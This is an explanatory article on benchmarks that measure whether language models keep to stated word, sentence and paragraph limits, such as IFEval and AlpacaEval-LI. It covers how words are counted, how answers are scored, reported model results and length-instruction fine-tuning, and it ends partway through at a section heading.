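# Benchmarks that test whether language models keep to stated word, sentence and token limits

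## What a length limit asks for and how a program checks it

People often ask language models for text of a stated length, such as a summary of no more than 100 words, an essay of at least 1,500, or a caption of exactly eight. To measure how well models keep to such limits, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a fixed way of scoring the replies. Length suits this kind of test because, unlike the quality of a summary, it can be scored without judgement. A short program can count the words once someone has decided what counts as a word.

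### At-most, at-least and exact limits

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, adds a limit to each request using a sentence with two slots, one for the kind of limit and one for the number. For example, a question about how to start investing can come with the sentence "Your answer must be at most 100 words long", where "at least" or "equal to" can replace "at most".

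The number in the sentence is the target length. An at-most limit makes it a maximum, an at-least limit makes it a minimum, and an exact limit makes it the one length to match. An answer longer than the target overshoots and a shorter one undershoots, so 125 words is an overshoot of 25 and 80 words an undershoot of 20. Whether either is a failure depends on the kind of limit:

| Answer length | Length deviation | At most 100 | At least 100 | Exactly 100 | Between 90 and 110 |
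|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | −20% | kept | broken | broken | broken |
| 95 words | −5% | kept | broken | broken | kept |
| 100 words | 0% | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 125 words | +25% | broken | kept | broken | broken |

An answer complies with a maximum word count however far below it falls. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) added maximum word counts to the requests in two existing benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and called the new version of the first AlpacaEval-LI. In one example, a model they had trained to obey such limits answers a user who wants nicer handwriting. It wrote 456 words with no limit, and 70, 31 and 12 words when given maximums of 80, 40 and 20. All three limited answers comply, though the last is 40% below its maximum. A one-word answer would also have complied, so a benchmark that sets maximums needs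 a separate check that the answers are still useful.

The second column of the table shows the length deviation, which puts the size and direction of a miss into one number:

length deviation = (output length − target length) ÷ target length

Dividing the difference in length by the target makes short and long requests comparable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an answer that is 100 words too long has a deviation of 625% at a target of 16 words and about 1% at a target of 8,192. The deviation can't go below −100%, which is an empty answer, but it has no upper limit. Positive and negative deviations can also cancel out when averaged. At a target of 64 words, an empty answer and a 128-word answer have deviations of −100% and +100%, which average to zero, the same as two answers of exactly 64 words. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the sign before averaging when they summarise a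 model's results under exact limits.

A simpler measure is the violation rate, the share of responses that break the stated limit. If 7 of 20 answers exceed their maximum, the rate is 35%. The rate ignores how far an answer runs over, so with a maximum of 100 words, answers of 101 and 400 words count equally. A model that always writes 102 words against that maximum has a violation rate of 100% but a length deviation of only 2%, which most users would forgive.

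A tolerance band accepts a range of lengths around the target, as in the last column of the table. Sometimes the band is part of the instruction, so the model can aim for it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of many kinds of checkable instruction, including length instructions such as "Write 450 to 500 words". The WISE tests, described in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), include requests for 8 to 12 words as well as exact targets of 5, 8, 10 and 12. A nine-word answer falls within the 8-to-12 range but fails an exact target of 10. In other cases the band exists only in the scoring. An instruction to write "around" 300 words names no range, so whoever writes the checker has to choose one.

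Whether a maximum includes the limit itself depends on the phrasing. One IFEval prompt sets a limit of "less than 487 words", which read literally rules out an answer of exactly 487, while "at most 487" allows it. The code for *MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems with added instructions, reuses checker code from Google Research that defines "less than" as strictly fewer than the threshold and "at least" as including the threshold. A difference of one word rarely matters when the limit is 487 words, but it does when the limit is 10.

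### Writing without a word counter

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If "handwriting" is split into "hand" and "writing", it takes up two tokens, so a limit of 50 tokens leaves room for fewer than 50 such words. At each step, the model uses the request and its unfinished answer to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the end. The answer stops when the software picks a special end token. This process doesn't keep a running count of words, so the model can judge how much it has written only from the text itself. To meet an exact limit, it has to make the end token likely after one particular word, which also has to be a sensible place to finish a sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that models often misjudged the length of their own output when asked to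 append a word count. Reasoning models, which write intermediate working before the visible answer, can partly get around this problem by drafting an answer in the working and counting the words there.

A stated limit differs from a cap on output tokens, which is a setting in the software that runs the model. When the output reaches the cap, the text stops, even in the middle of a sentence. Zhan and colleagues cap outputs at 120 tokens in tests that ask for a dozen words or fewer, so answers seldom reach the cap and the model has to end them itself. Zhang and colleagues set the cap at 65,536 tokens, or the model's own maximum if that is smaller, so that it cuts off as few long answers as possible.

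### Why models tend to write at length

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a human or a second language model picks the better of two answers to the same request. Training then makes answers like the winners more probable. Yuan and colleagues report from earlier studies that both human and model judges tend to pick the longer answer, and that models trained on their choices learn to write longer ones. One of those studies found that optimising for length explained a significant part of the improvement usually credited to this kind of training. Another found that simply choosing the longest examples in a training set gave results that were hard to beat.

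The same preference distorts benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which report how often a model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. A wordier model can score higher without being more helpful. To correct for this, AlpacaEval's developers fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice partly from answer length, then remove the length term. Yuan and colleagues found that length still affected the corrected scores. They raised one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length limits in the requests.

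Longer answers are sometimes better, and Yuan and colleagues allow that part of the apparent bias toward length may be a natural liking for detail. They also note that longer answers are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which raters can miss. Their main complaint is that most requests leave the right length open. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the reader is on a phone or preparing an article. Adding "300 words or less" makes the wanted length explicit, so padding beyond it becomes an error instead of an advantage. A judge may still prefer an answer of 290 words to an equally good one of 150, but the limit restricts how much a model can gain by writing more. The studies behind this account date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't establish how strong the preference is in more recent judges.

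### What counts as a word

All of these measures rest on a count, and benchmarks do not count alike. The procedure by which a program decides how many words a text has is its counting rule. Take the sentence "The well-known model didn't stop at 1,024 words." Five of its words are the same under any sensible rule. The other three items, a hyphenated word, a contraction and a number with a comma, are where the rules part:

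| Counting rule | Benchmark | "well-known", "didn't" and "1,024" become | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the text at spaces | WISE | well-known / didn't / 1,024 | 8 |
| NLTK tokens without punctuation | AlpacaEval-LI | well-known / did / n't / 1,024 | 9 |
| Runs of unaccented letters, digits and apostrophes | LIFEBench | well / known / didn't / 1 / 024 | 10 |
| Runs of letters, digits and underscores | IFEval | well / known / didn / t / 1 / 024 | 11 |

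The first total comes from the line of code that Zhan and colleagues published, which splits the text at spaces and line breaks and counts the pieces. Hyphens, apostrophes and commas don't affect the count. Word processors count in much the same way, so this rule comes closest to what a user would see when checking the answer.

Yuan and colleagues count words with the word tokenizer of NLTK, a Python library for processing language, and discard punctuation marks. (NLTK's tokens are units of grammar, unrelated to the tokens a model writes.) The tokenizer splits a contraction into its two parts, so "didn't" counts as two words. Among their printed examples, the shortest handwriting answer has 11 words when split at spaces, but they list it at 12 because "I'd" counts as two.

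Zhang and colleagues describe LIFEBench's word-counting rule in words and also print it as a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against the text, but the two versions differ. The description includes hyphenated words and contractions among English words, which suggests that "well-known" should count once. The printed pattern allows apostrophes but not hyphens, so it splits "well-known" in two. It also splits "1,024" at the comma. The pattern gives the total of 10, while a program that kept hyphenated words whole would return 9.

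The IFEval figure is the least certain of the four. Zhou and colleagues give no word-counting rule in the main text of their paper and leave it to their released code. The total of 11 is based on the pattern usually associated with that code, which counts any unbroken run of letters, digits or underscores as a word. An apostrophe therefore ends a word just as a space does, so "didn't" counts as two words, "didn" and "t".

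Layout can make the counts differ more than hyphens do. If each line of a ten-point list starts with an asterisk and a space, splitting at spaces counts the asterisks as ten extra words, while the other three rules add none. The count also depends on how much of the output the program includes. Zhan and colleagues count everything the user can see, including headings and opening remarks, so a model asked for ten words that introduces a ten-word answer with "Sure, here it is:" has written 14 words and fails. Some languages, such as Chinese, do not put spaces between words, so a Chinese paragraph without spaces would count as one word under the WISE rule. Zhang and colleagues, who test models in English and Chinese, count each Chinese character as one, so a target of 1,024 in Chinese means 1,024 characters.

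For short exact targets, the choice of counting rule can decide whether an answer passes. If a request called for exactly ten words, the sample sentence above would pass under LIFEBench's printed pattern and fail under the other three rules. Ordinary sentences can also get different counts. Zhan and colleagues list "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." as a correct answer for a five-word target. Splitting at spaces gives five words, as does LIFEBench's pattern, but NLTK counts six because it separates the "'s", and a pattern that breaks at apostrophes also counts six. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the text differently could change their compliance rates, and they limit their conclusions to differences between wordings scored under one rule. Percentages of exact compliance from two benchmarks with different rules are therefore not directly comparable, even when the target lengths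 are the same.

At moderate lengths, the word-counting rule matters for answers close to the limit. Suppose the maximum is 200 words and a model writes 198, counted by spaces, including five contractions such as "don't". NLTK splits each contraction in two and counts 203, so the answer fails. An answer of 150 words would pass under either rule, and one of 300 would fail.

The choice of counting rule hardly matters when a model misses a long target by a wide margin. Suppose the target is 2,000 words and the model stops at 1,000, counted by spaces, a deviation of −50%. The sample sentence has unusually many awkward items, and its highest count under the four rules is three-eighths above its lowest. If the whole answer were as dense with such items, its highest count would be 1,375 words, a deviation of −31%. The difference would be far smaller in ordinary prose, and the answer is hundreds of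 words short under any of the four rules.

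## 2023: length items in IFEval

Zhou and colleagues at Google and Yale University released IFEval in November 2023. It is a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, so no human or second model has to judge the answers. About a sixth of the instructions are length limits. Others include avoiding commas, answering in Hindi and ending with a set phrase. The researchers wanted a test that others could repeat cheaply and get the same result. Human raters are slow and inconsistent, and models that rate answers make mistakes.

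An earlier test of this kind appeared in 2023 in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, by Sun, Tian and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues describe that paper as concentrating on instructions that involve counting. CoDI-Eval, a benchmark of controlled writing from about the same time, also tests length, among other properties.

### Writing the prompts

IFEval has 25 types of instruction, and each prompt contains one, two or three of them. The example in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a guide to one public version of the test, has three instructions for summarizing a Wikipedia article, which are to write 300 words or more, use no commas and highlight at least three sections. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), who extended the test to French, Japanese and Spanish in *M-IFEval*, counted 305 English prompts with one instruction, 179 with two and 57 with three, which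 makes 834 instructions in all.

The obvious way to write such prompts is to take a request like "write an essay" and add instructions to the end. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. Randomly chosen instructions can conflict, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every limit has the same wording, a good score may only mean that the model copes with that wording. They therefore worked in four steps:

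1. They attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to the end of each basic request.
2. They gave a language model a few worked examples and used it to find illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They used a model in the same way to rephrase each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

The third step accounts for much of the variety in the finished set. One prompt is for a "600+ word" post, another sets a limit of "45 or less words", and in a third the user doesn't want "anything longer than 30 words". Some errors got past the fourth step. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a small number of flawed test cases, including a prompt that requires at least four "#" characters although the original checker could count only letters.

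### The four length types

Dussolle and colleagues also counted how often each type of instruction occurs. Four of the types concern length:

| Type | Instructions | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 52 | The number of words in the response |
| Sentences | 52 | The number of sentences in the response |
| Paragraphs | 27 | The number of paragraphs, with a divider of three asterisks between them |
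| Paragraphs with a set first word | 12 | The number of paragraphs, with blank lines between them, and the first word of one paragraph |

Together they come to 143 of the 834 instructions, or 17%.

Most of the word limits are minimums. Among the prompts that Zhou and colleagues print in their appendix, 30 set a minimum number of words, from 100 for a compliment to 1,200 for an essay on Sunni and Shi'a Muslims. Another 17 set a maximum, from 20 words for the answer to a riddle to 600 for a story. Two give a range, one of 100 to 120 words and the other of 600 to 700. Half of the minimums are 400 words or more, while most of the maximums are 100 or less.

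IFEval provides very little evidence about whether models keep to exact word counts. The paper's table of instruction types lists "around" a given number of words or sentences as a third relation besides "at least" and "at most", but none of the prompts in the appendix uses it. Seven give a bare number instead, such as "a 100-word advertisement" or a riddle "using only 10 words", which could mean either about that many words or exactly that many. The program doesn't check all of these numbers. For example, the prompt for a 500-word startup pitch also asks for at least 16 words in capitals, no commas, and fewer than two uses of the word "batted". Each prompt has at most three instructions, so the 500 words must be part of the basic request, and a 200-word answer could still get full marks.

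Sentence limits range from exactly one sentence to at least 100. The checking program relies on punctuation to count sentences. One prompt for a 40-sentence poem includes a reminder to use punctuation, presumably because the program would otherwise count too few sentences in verse.

The paragraph instructions do require exact numbers, but the numbers are small, mostly between two and six. They also test formatting as much as length. If a prompt asks for four paragraphs with asterisks between them, a model that separates four paragraphs with only blank lines fails. The 12 prompts that specify the first word of a paragraph are difficult in a different way, because the word often has nothing to do with the subject. In one, the fourth paragraph of a guide to installing a car seat has to begin with "elm".

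A few prompts combine limits so that each makes the other harder to meet. One requires at least 60 sentences in less than 600 words, so the sentences must average fewer than ten words. Another requires at least 250 words in fewer than five sentences, an average of more than 60 words per sentence. The prompt with the 45-word maximum also requires the model to repeat the request before answering it. The repeated text is 32 words long, which leaves 13 for a summary of the article.

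### Strict and loose scoring

Under strict scoring, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this fails some answers that most people would accept. If a user asks for an email ending in a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text prevent an exact match. They therefore added a loose score, which uses three edits:

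- removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text
- removing the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, in case it is a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

The program checks eight versions of each response: the original, three with one edit, three with two edits, and one with all three. The response passes if any version follows the instruction.

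For word limits this can go badly wrong, and Zhou and colleagues give the example themselves: deleting a line can make a response that broke its limit look compliant. Suppose a user asks for at most 100 words and gets three paragraphs of 60, 80 and 60 words, each of which is a single line in the file:

| Version | Words | At most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 200 | broken |
| Without the first line | 140 | broken |
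| Without the last line | 140 | broken |
| Without the first and last lines | 80 | kept |

The other four versions are the same texts without asterisks, which leaves the word counts unchanged. The answer passes even though it is twice as long as the user allowed. In other cases the loose score is fairer, such as when only an opening remark puts an answer over its maximum length.

Loose scoring is also lenient only toward answers that are too long. Removing lines can bring such an answer under a maximum, but none of the eight versions is longer than the original, so an answer that falls short of a minimum still fails. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict score, and for length limits the strict score is safer to use.

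IFEval reports both scores at two levels. The instruction-level score is the percentage of instructions that the model follows. The prompt-level score is the percentage of prompts in which it follows every instruction, so a response that keeps to its word limit but contains a forbidden comma fails.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested two models in 2023, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's model at the time:

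| Model | Instructions, strict | Instructions, loose | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.57% | 85.37% | 76.89% | 79.30% |
| PaLM 2 S | 55.76% | 59.11% | 43.07% | 46.95% |

The IFEval paper warns against comparing the models directly because they differ greatly in size. It charts each category separately, but the headline figures average all 25 instruction types, and length limits have little effect on them. A model that broke every length limit and followed every other instruction would score 83% at the instruction level, about the same as GPT-4. A model that broke only the word limits would score 94%.

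A year later, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) ran nine models through IFEval three times each for *EUREKA*, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They broke the results down by category because the single IFEval figure often given in announcements of new models can hide meaningful differences. The strongest model in each family scored between 80% and 82% on their strict prompt-level measure, but scores varied much more between categories of instruction. Stronger models came close to 100% on the language of the response and on required content such as a postscript, and some reached about 90% on punctuation and on set openings or endings. Models followed instructions on length and keywords less than 80% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on length than the others.

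However, small differences between models in one category mean little. Even at the setting meant to make output repeatable, Gemini 1.5 Pro's results differed across three runs on 14% of a random sample of IFEval prompts. Balachandran and colleagues estimate that such variation can move a category score by one to four percentage points.

IFEval's length category includes the paragraph instructions, with their dividers and set first words, so the Microsoft figures don't show that models kept fewer than 80% of their word limits. Dussolle and colleagues give separate figures for each type of instruction, averaged over eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under strict scoring, the models followed 82.2% of word limits, 80.5% of paragraph counts and 76.4% of sentence limits, but only 67.6% of the instructions with a set first word. These averages pool English with the other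 languages in the test (Japanese has no word limits), so they may not match the English results alone. They do suggest that instructions other than word limits account for part of the weakness in the length category. Length was not unusually hard, since instructions to use a letter a certain number of times averaged 71.2%, lower than any length type except the set first word.

Overall scores have since risen close to 100%. For *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) translated the prompts into 14 South Asian languages and tested models on the English originals for comparison, using the 321 prompts that had a correct translation in every language. In English, Gemini 3 Flash followed every instruction in 96.3% of these prompts, Gemini 3 Pro in 95.3% and GPT-5 in 95.0%, so first and third place are about four prompts apart. Some much smaller models now do well too. Qwen3-4B, with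 4 billion parameters, reached 85.0%. GPT-4 scored 79.3% on the comparable measure in 2023, but on all 541 prompts, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

These recent figures use loose scoring, so an answer over its maximum can still count as a success. They come from models released in 2025, and newer models have even less room to improve. Developers have had the prompts since 2023 and may have trained on them or on close imitations. EvalScope's *IFBench* describes a newer Allen Institute for AI benchmark with 58 different constraints as a response to that problem.

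Jayakumar and colleagues report results by category mainly as the gap between English and each other language. Their length category contains only word, sentence and paragraph counts, because they class the instruction to use a set first word as a keyword instruction. In Hindi, which had the smallest gap on length of the 14 languages, models still scored 11 to 16 percentage points lower than in English. The gap was larger, at 28 points, for prompts that required an answer in English with particular capitalisation. Neither these gaps nor the near-perfect totals show how well the models kept length limits in English.

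Jayakumar and colleagues note that a request for a certain number of sentences or paragraphs may not carry over directly from English to other languages. For a second set of prompts, they started from existing passages in each language, counted the sentences and paragraphs, and had a model write a request that such a passage would satisfy. They also replaced the tools that split text into words and sentences, since a rule made for English can miscount other scripts.

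### Slack limits and hidden misses

Even a perfect score on the length items would leave much unknown about how well a model keeps to length limits, because some limits are so loose that a model could ignore them and still pass. The paper's own example asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year, in less than 487 words. The sample answer has 11 words, so it would also have passed under the 150-word limit that the same question has in the appendix. Another prompt asks for a limerick, which has only five short lines, in less than 100 words. A model could not ignore the limit and still pass on the prompt that asks for advice on a reflective essay in no more than 30 words, yet all three prompts count equally in the score.

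A failed item is just as hard to interpret, because IFEval's pass-or-fail marks, like the violation rate, don't measure how far a response falls outside the limit. If the minimum is 1,200 words, responses of 1,190 and 300 words both fail.

Scores also depend on the mix of minimums and maximums. The appendix has 49 prompts with a minimum, a maximum or a range. A model that wrote 1,300 words for each, regardless of the limit stated, would meet all 30 minimums and pass 61% of the prompts on word count. A model that always wrote ten words would meet all 17 maximums but pass only 35%. Since developers' training tends to favour long answers, a high score on these items may partly reflect a habit of writing at length. To separate that habit from control over length, a test would have to give the same request with several different limits, and IFEval generally gives each request only one.

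## 2024: AlpacaEval and MT-Bench with word limits added

IFEval checks whether an answer keeps to its limit, but not whether the answer is good. In June 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University released AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI, which score both. LI stands for "length-instructed".

### Stating a length instead of correcting for it

Yuan and colleagues want requests to state a length because most leave it open. AlpacaEval 2 instead keeps the requests unchanged and adjusts the win rates for answer length afterwards, using the statistical correction that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).

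According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the length correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But it estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, regardless of what the user needs. Yuan and colleagues see a similar problem in training methods that penalise long answers, because these methods assume that each request has one best length.

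The correction also needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate how length affects that model's win rate, so it is less reliable when either kind is scarce. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a model for which the correction may have failed. The model's answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average, perhaps leaving too few short ones for a reliable estimate.

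A drawback of stated limits is that they change the request. A model that does well within 150 words may still ramble when the user gives no limit, which is the situation the corrected win rate measures. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* treats the preferred length as varying with the request, but for training it adjusts how much length counts toward the score instead of adding a limit. Developers still use the correction. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

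### Building the prompts

Yuan and colleagues built AlpacaEval-LI in four steps:

1. They collected answers to each original prompt from GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, with no limit.
2. They counted the words and took the length of the shortest answer as the limit.
3. They put a sentence before the prompt with that number in it, such as "Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less."
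4. They kept the shortest answer as the baseline, against which the judge compares every other model's answer.

Each prompt has its own word limit, and a strong model has already answered the prompt within it. The version of AlpacaEval with word limits uses 802 of the original 805 prompts, because the other three already contained a length limit. The average limit is 180 words, according to *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Most limits are between 50 and 300 words.

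MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each normally has a follow-up question, but Yuan and colleagues used only the first question, with three different limits, for a total of 240 prompts. They write that they sampled the three limits, and they let the models' output vary at random, so they probably ran the models several times and used the length of the shortest answer each time. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) instead describe the limits as the lengths of the three models' answers. If so, two of the three limits would be easier to meet than one based on the shortest answer.

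Yuan and colleagues also report that 91.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, written with no limit, exceed the AlpacaEval-LI limits, as do 57.8% of Claude 3 Opus's and 49.7% of Mistral Large's. An ordinary answer from one of these three models stays within the limit only if it is the shortest of the three, and the shortest answer is the baseline. Mistral Large therefore supplied about half of the baseline answers, Claude 3 Opus about 42% and GPT-4 Turbo about 9%, with a few ties.

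The baseline therefore comes mostly from the two weaker models. As evidence of the baseline's quality, Yuan and colleagues cite the three models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which are 50%, 40.5% and 32.7%. Without the correction, Claude 3 Opus has 29.1% and Mistral Large 21.4%.

### Scoring an answer

An answer that exceeds its limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the baseline and picks the better one. The judge's prompt contains the original request without the limit, so the comparison is based only on quality.

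Suppose the prompt asks how to stop a door from squeaking, and the ordinary answers have 310 words from GPT-4 Turbo, 190 from Claude 3 Opus and 230 from Mistral Large. The limit is then 190 words and Claude's answer is the baseline. Four other models answer the prompt with the limit added:

| Length of answer | Within the limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words | yes | the judge compares it with the 190-word baseline |
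| 185 words | yes | the judge compares it with the 190-word baseline |
| 191 words | no | automatic loss |
| 1,190 words | no | automatic loss |

The benchmark reports a violation rate and a win rate for each model. Because every violation counts as a loss, a model that breaks 40% of its limits can't have a win rate above 60%.

### Results for models from 2024

These are the AlpacaEval-LI results for six of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested. The fourth column is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit, which shows how often a model won when the judge did compare its answer:

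| Model | Violation rate | Win rate | Wins among compliant answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% | 187 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% | 180 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% | 183 |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% | 158 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% | 154 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% | 145 |

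Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest win rate because it seldom lost automatically. GPT-4 Turbo lost almost half its comparisons that way but won 58% of the rest. The fourth column is only a rough guide to quality, since each model complied on a different set of prompts and may have complied more often on the easier ones.

Violations had little to do with general ability, as the smallest model in the table had the fewest. The average lengths suggest that they depended more on how close to the limit each model wrote. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 180 to 187 words, about the same as the average limit of 180, while the Llama 3 models averaged about 150. A model that responds to "190 words or less" by writing about 190 words will slightly exceed the limit roughly half the time, while one that writes about 160 will usually comply even if it controls length no better. The violation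 rate therefore doesn't distinguish poor length control from writing too close to the limit.

GPT-4 Turbo violated limits most often when they were above 200 words, and Claude 3 Opus showed a similar pattern. This doesn't fit the common claim that models write too much mainly for short targets, although AlpacaEval-LI has few limits that most users would call long.

On MT-Bench-LI, the violation rate was 44.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 37.9% for Claude 3 Opus, close to their AlpacaEval-LI results. But the larger Llama 3 model's rate was 20.3%, double its AlpacaEval-LI rate, and the smaller one's rose from 7.0% to 20.0%. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the increase. One possible reason is that MT-Bench has more mathematics and coding questions, whose answers are harder to shorten.

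Leading models shortened their answers considerably when the prompt stated a word limit, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that these models fail to follow length instructions. With no limit, GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 277 words, and 77.1% were longer than the limits used in AlpacaEval-LI. Stating the limit reduced the average by about a third. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's average fell from 302 words to 154, and the share of its answers over the limit fell from 84.2% to 10.2%.

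### Training models to keep to a maximum

Yuan and colleagues also developed length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) to train models to obey limits. It changes preference pairs, each with a request, a winning answer and a losing one. The researchers then train a model on the changed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, and call the combination LIFT-DPO.

They took 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human rankings, and set aside 223 whose two answers differed by fewer than ten words. From each remaining pair they made two new ones:

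- **A loose limit**, ten words above the length of the longer answer. Both answers comply, so the winner stays the same.
- **A tight limit**, chosen at random between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer complies, so it becomes the winner even if people preferred the longer one.

For example, suppose people preferred a 180-word answer to a 120-word one. With a limit of 190 words, the 180-word answer still wins. With a limit of 150, it is too long, so the 120-word answer wins. If people had preferred the 120-word answer, it would win under either limit.

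This produced 5,954 new pairs, which the researchers combined with the originals so that the model would also see requests without limits. The longer answer originally won in 1,894 pairs, so by this rule 1,894 of the new pairs should have the opposite winner. The paper gives 1,083, probably by mistake, since that is the number of pairs where the shorter answer originally won.

The table compares ordinary DPO with LIFT-DPO on AlpacaEval-LI:

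| Starting model | Violation rate, DPO | Violation rate, LIFT-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

Most of the improvement in win rate came from fewer automatic losses. Among answers that met the limit, Llama-3-8B-Base won about 12% of comparisons with either method, and Llama-2-70B-Base rose from about 13% to 15%. The training taught models to meet the limit without making their compliant answers much better or worse.

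For comparison, Yuan and colleagues tried R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length during training. At the stronger of two settings, Llama-2-70B-Base still broke 45.0% of the limits. R-DPO made answers shorter in general but didn't teach the model to adjust to a particular word limit, which supports their case against penalties.

On the standard AlpacaEval 2, which has no added limits, LIFT-DPO had mixed results compared with ordinary DPO, although the paper reports that it did no harm. The uncorrected win rate rose by 1.3 percentage points for Llama-2-70B-Base but fell by 3.1 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-corrected win rate rose for three of the four models and fell for Llama-2-70B-Chat, from 23.3% to 20.5%.

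To make the benchmark harder, the researchers multiplied every limit by factors from 0.9 down to 0.1. At 0.1, nearly all the limits were under 50 words, and limits that short were rare in the training data. The violation rate for Llama-2-70B-Base with ordinary DPO climbed to almost 100%. With LIFT-DPO, it stayed below 10% at every factor, and below 20% on MT-Bench-LI.

Yuan and colleagues only tightened the limits. They report these tests as violation rates, so a model that replied to every limit with a single short sentence would have scored as well as one that adjusted its answers to the limit. The LIFT-DPO model in the handwriting example did adjust its answers to the word limit, but one example doesn't show how it behaved across 802 prompts.

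### Answers far below the limit

Cai and colleagues found that training of this kind can produce models that meet maximums by writing almost nothing. They extended LIFT with minimum limits, worded "or more", and called the result LIFT-plus. They then trained four models with it and tested them on the AlpacaEval-LI prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than one from the same model before preference training:

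| Starting model | Within the limit | Average words | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 86.8% | 107 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 24 | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 35 | 1.0% |

Two of these models have a violation rate of zero, but their answers are almost useless. Their win rates show this, so a violation rate from AlpacaEval-LI means little without the win rate.

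The relabelling may explain this. In the pairs that Yuan and colleagues started from, excluding those of similar length, the shorter answer won 36% of the time. Under their rule, the shorter answer always wins when the limit is tight, so it wins in 68% of the new pairs. A model could therefore learn to answer briefly whenever a prompt mentions a maximum, without paying much attention to the number.

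However, this is weaker evidence against LIFT itself. Answers from Yuan and colleagues' LIFT-DPO models averaged 140 to 161 words and won at least as often as those from models trained with ordinary DPO. The added minimums and the amount of training may each have contributed to the difference. Yuan and colleagues stopped training when win rates on a separate set of prompts began to fall. Cai and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers during training, on part of the LIFT-plus data. These quickly learned to recognise length violations, then got worse at judging quality.

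Cai and colleagues propose an alternative that never reverses a human preference. It compares how well one answer fits two requests, rather than how well two answers fit one request. The model learns that an answer fits a request less well if the request adds a limit that the answer breaks, and better if it adds a limit that the answer keeps. With this method, the two Instruct models also met every limit, but they wrote 108 and 90 words on average and won 51% and 65% of comparisons.

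Cai and colleagues also made a second version of AlpacaEval-LI by changing "or less" to "or more" and keeping the same numbers. They tested models with ordinary DPO on both versions, and the results for two of them show why a test needs both directions:

| Model with ordinary DPO | Keeps "or less" | Average words | Keeps "or more" | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 5.7% | 544 | 99.8% | 681 |
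| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.7% | 137 | 84.3% | 250 |

The base model writes more than 500 words whichever kind of limit it is given, so it fails almost every maximum and passes almost every minimum. The Instruct model adjusts the length of its response to the instruction. A benchmark with only minimums would have ranked the base model higher.

### Tight limits, narrow misses and the judge

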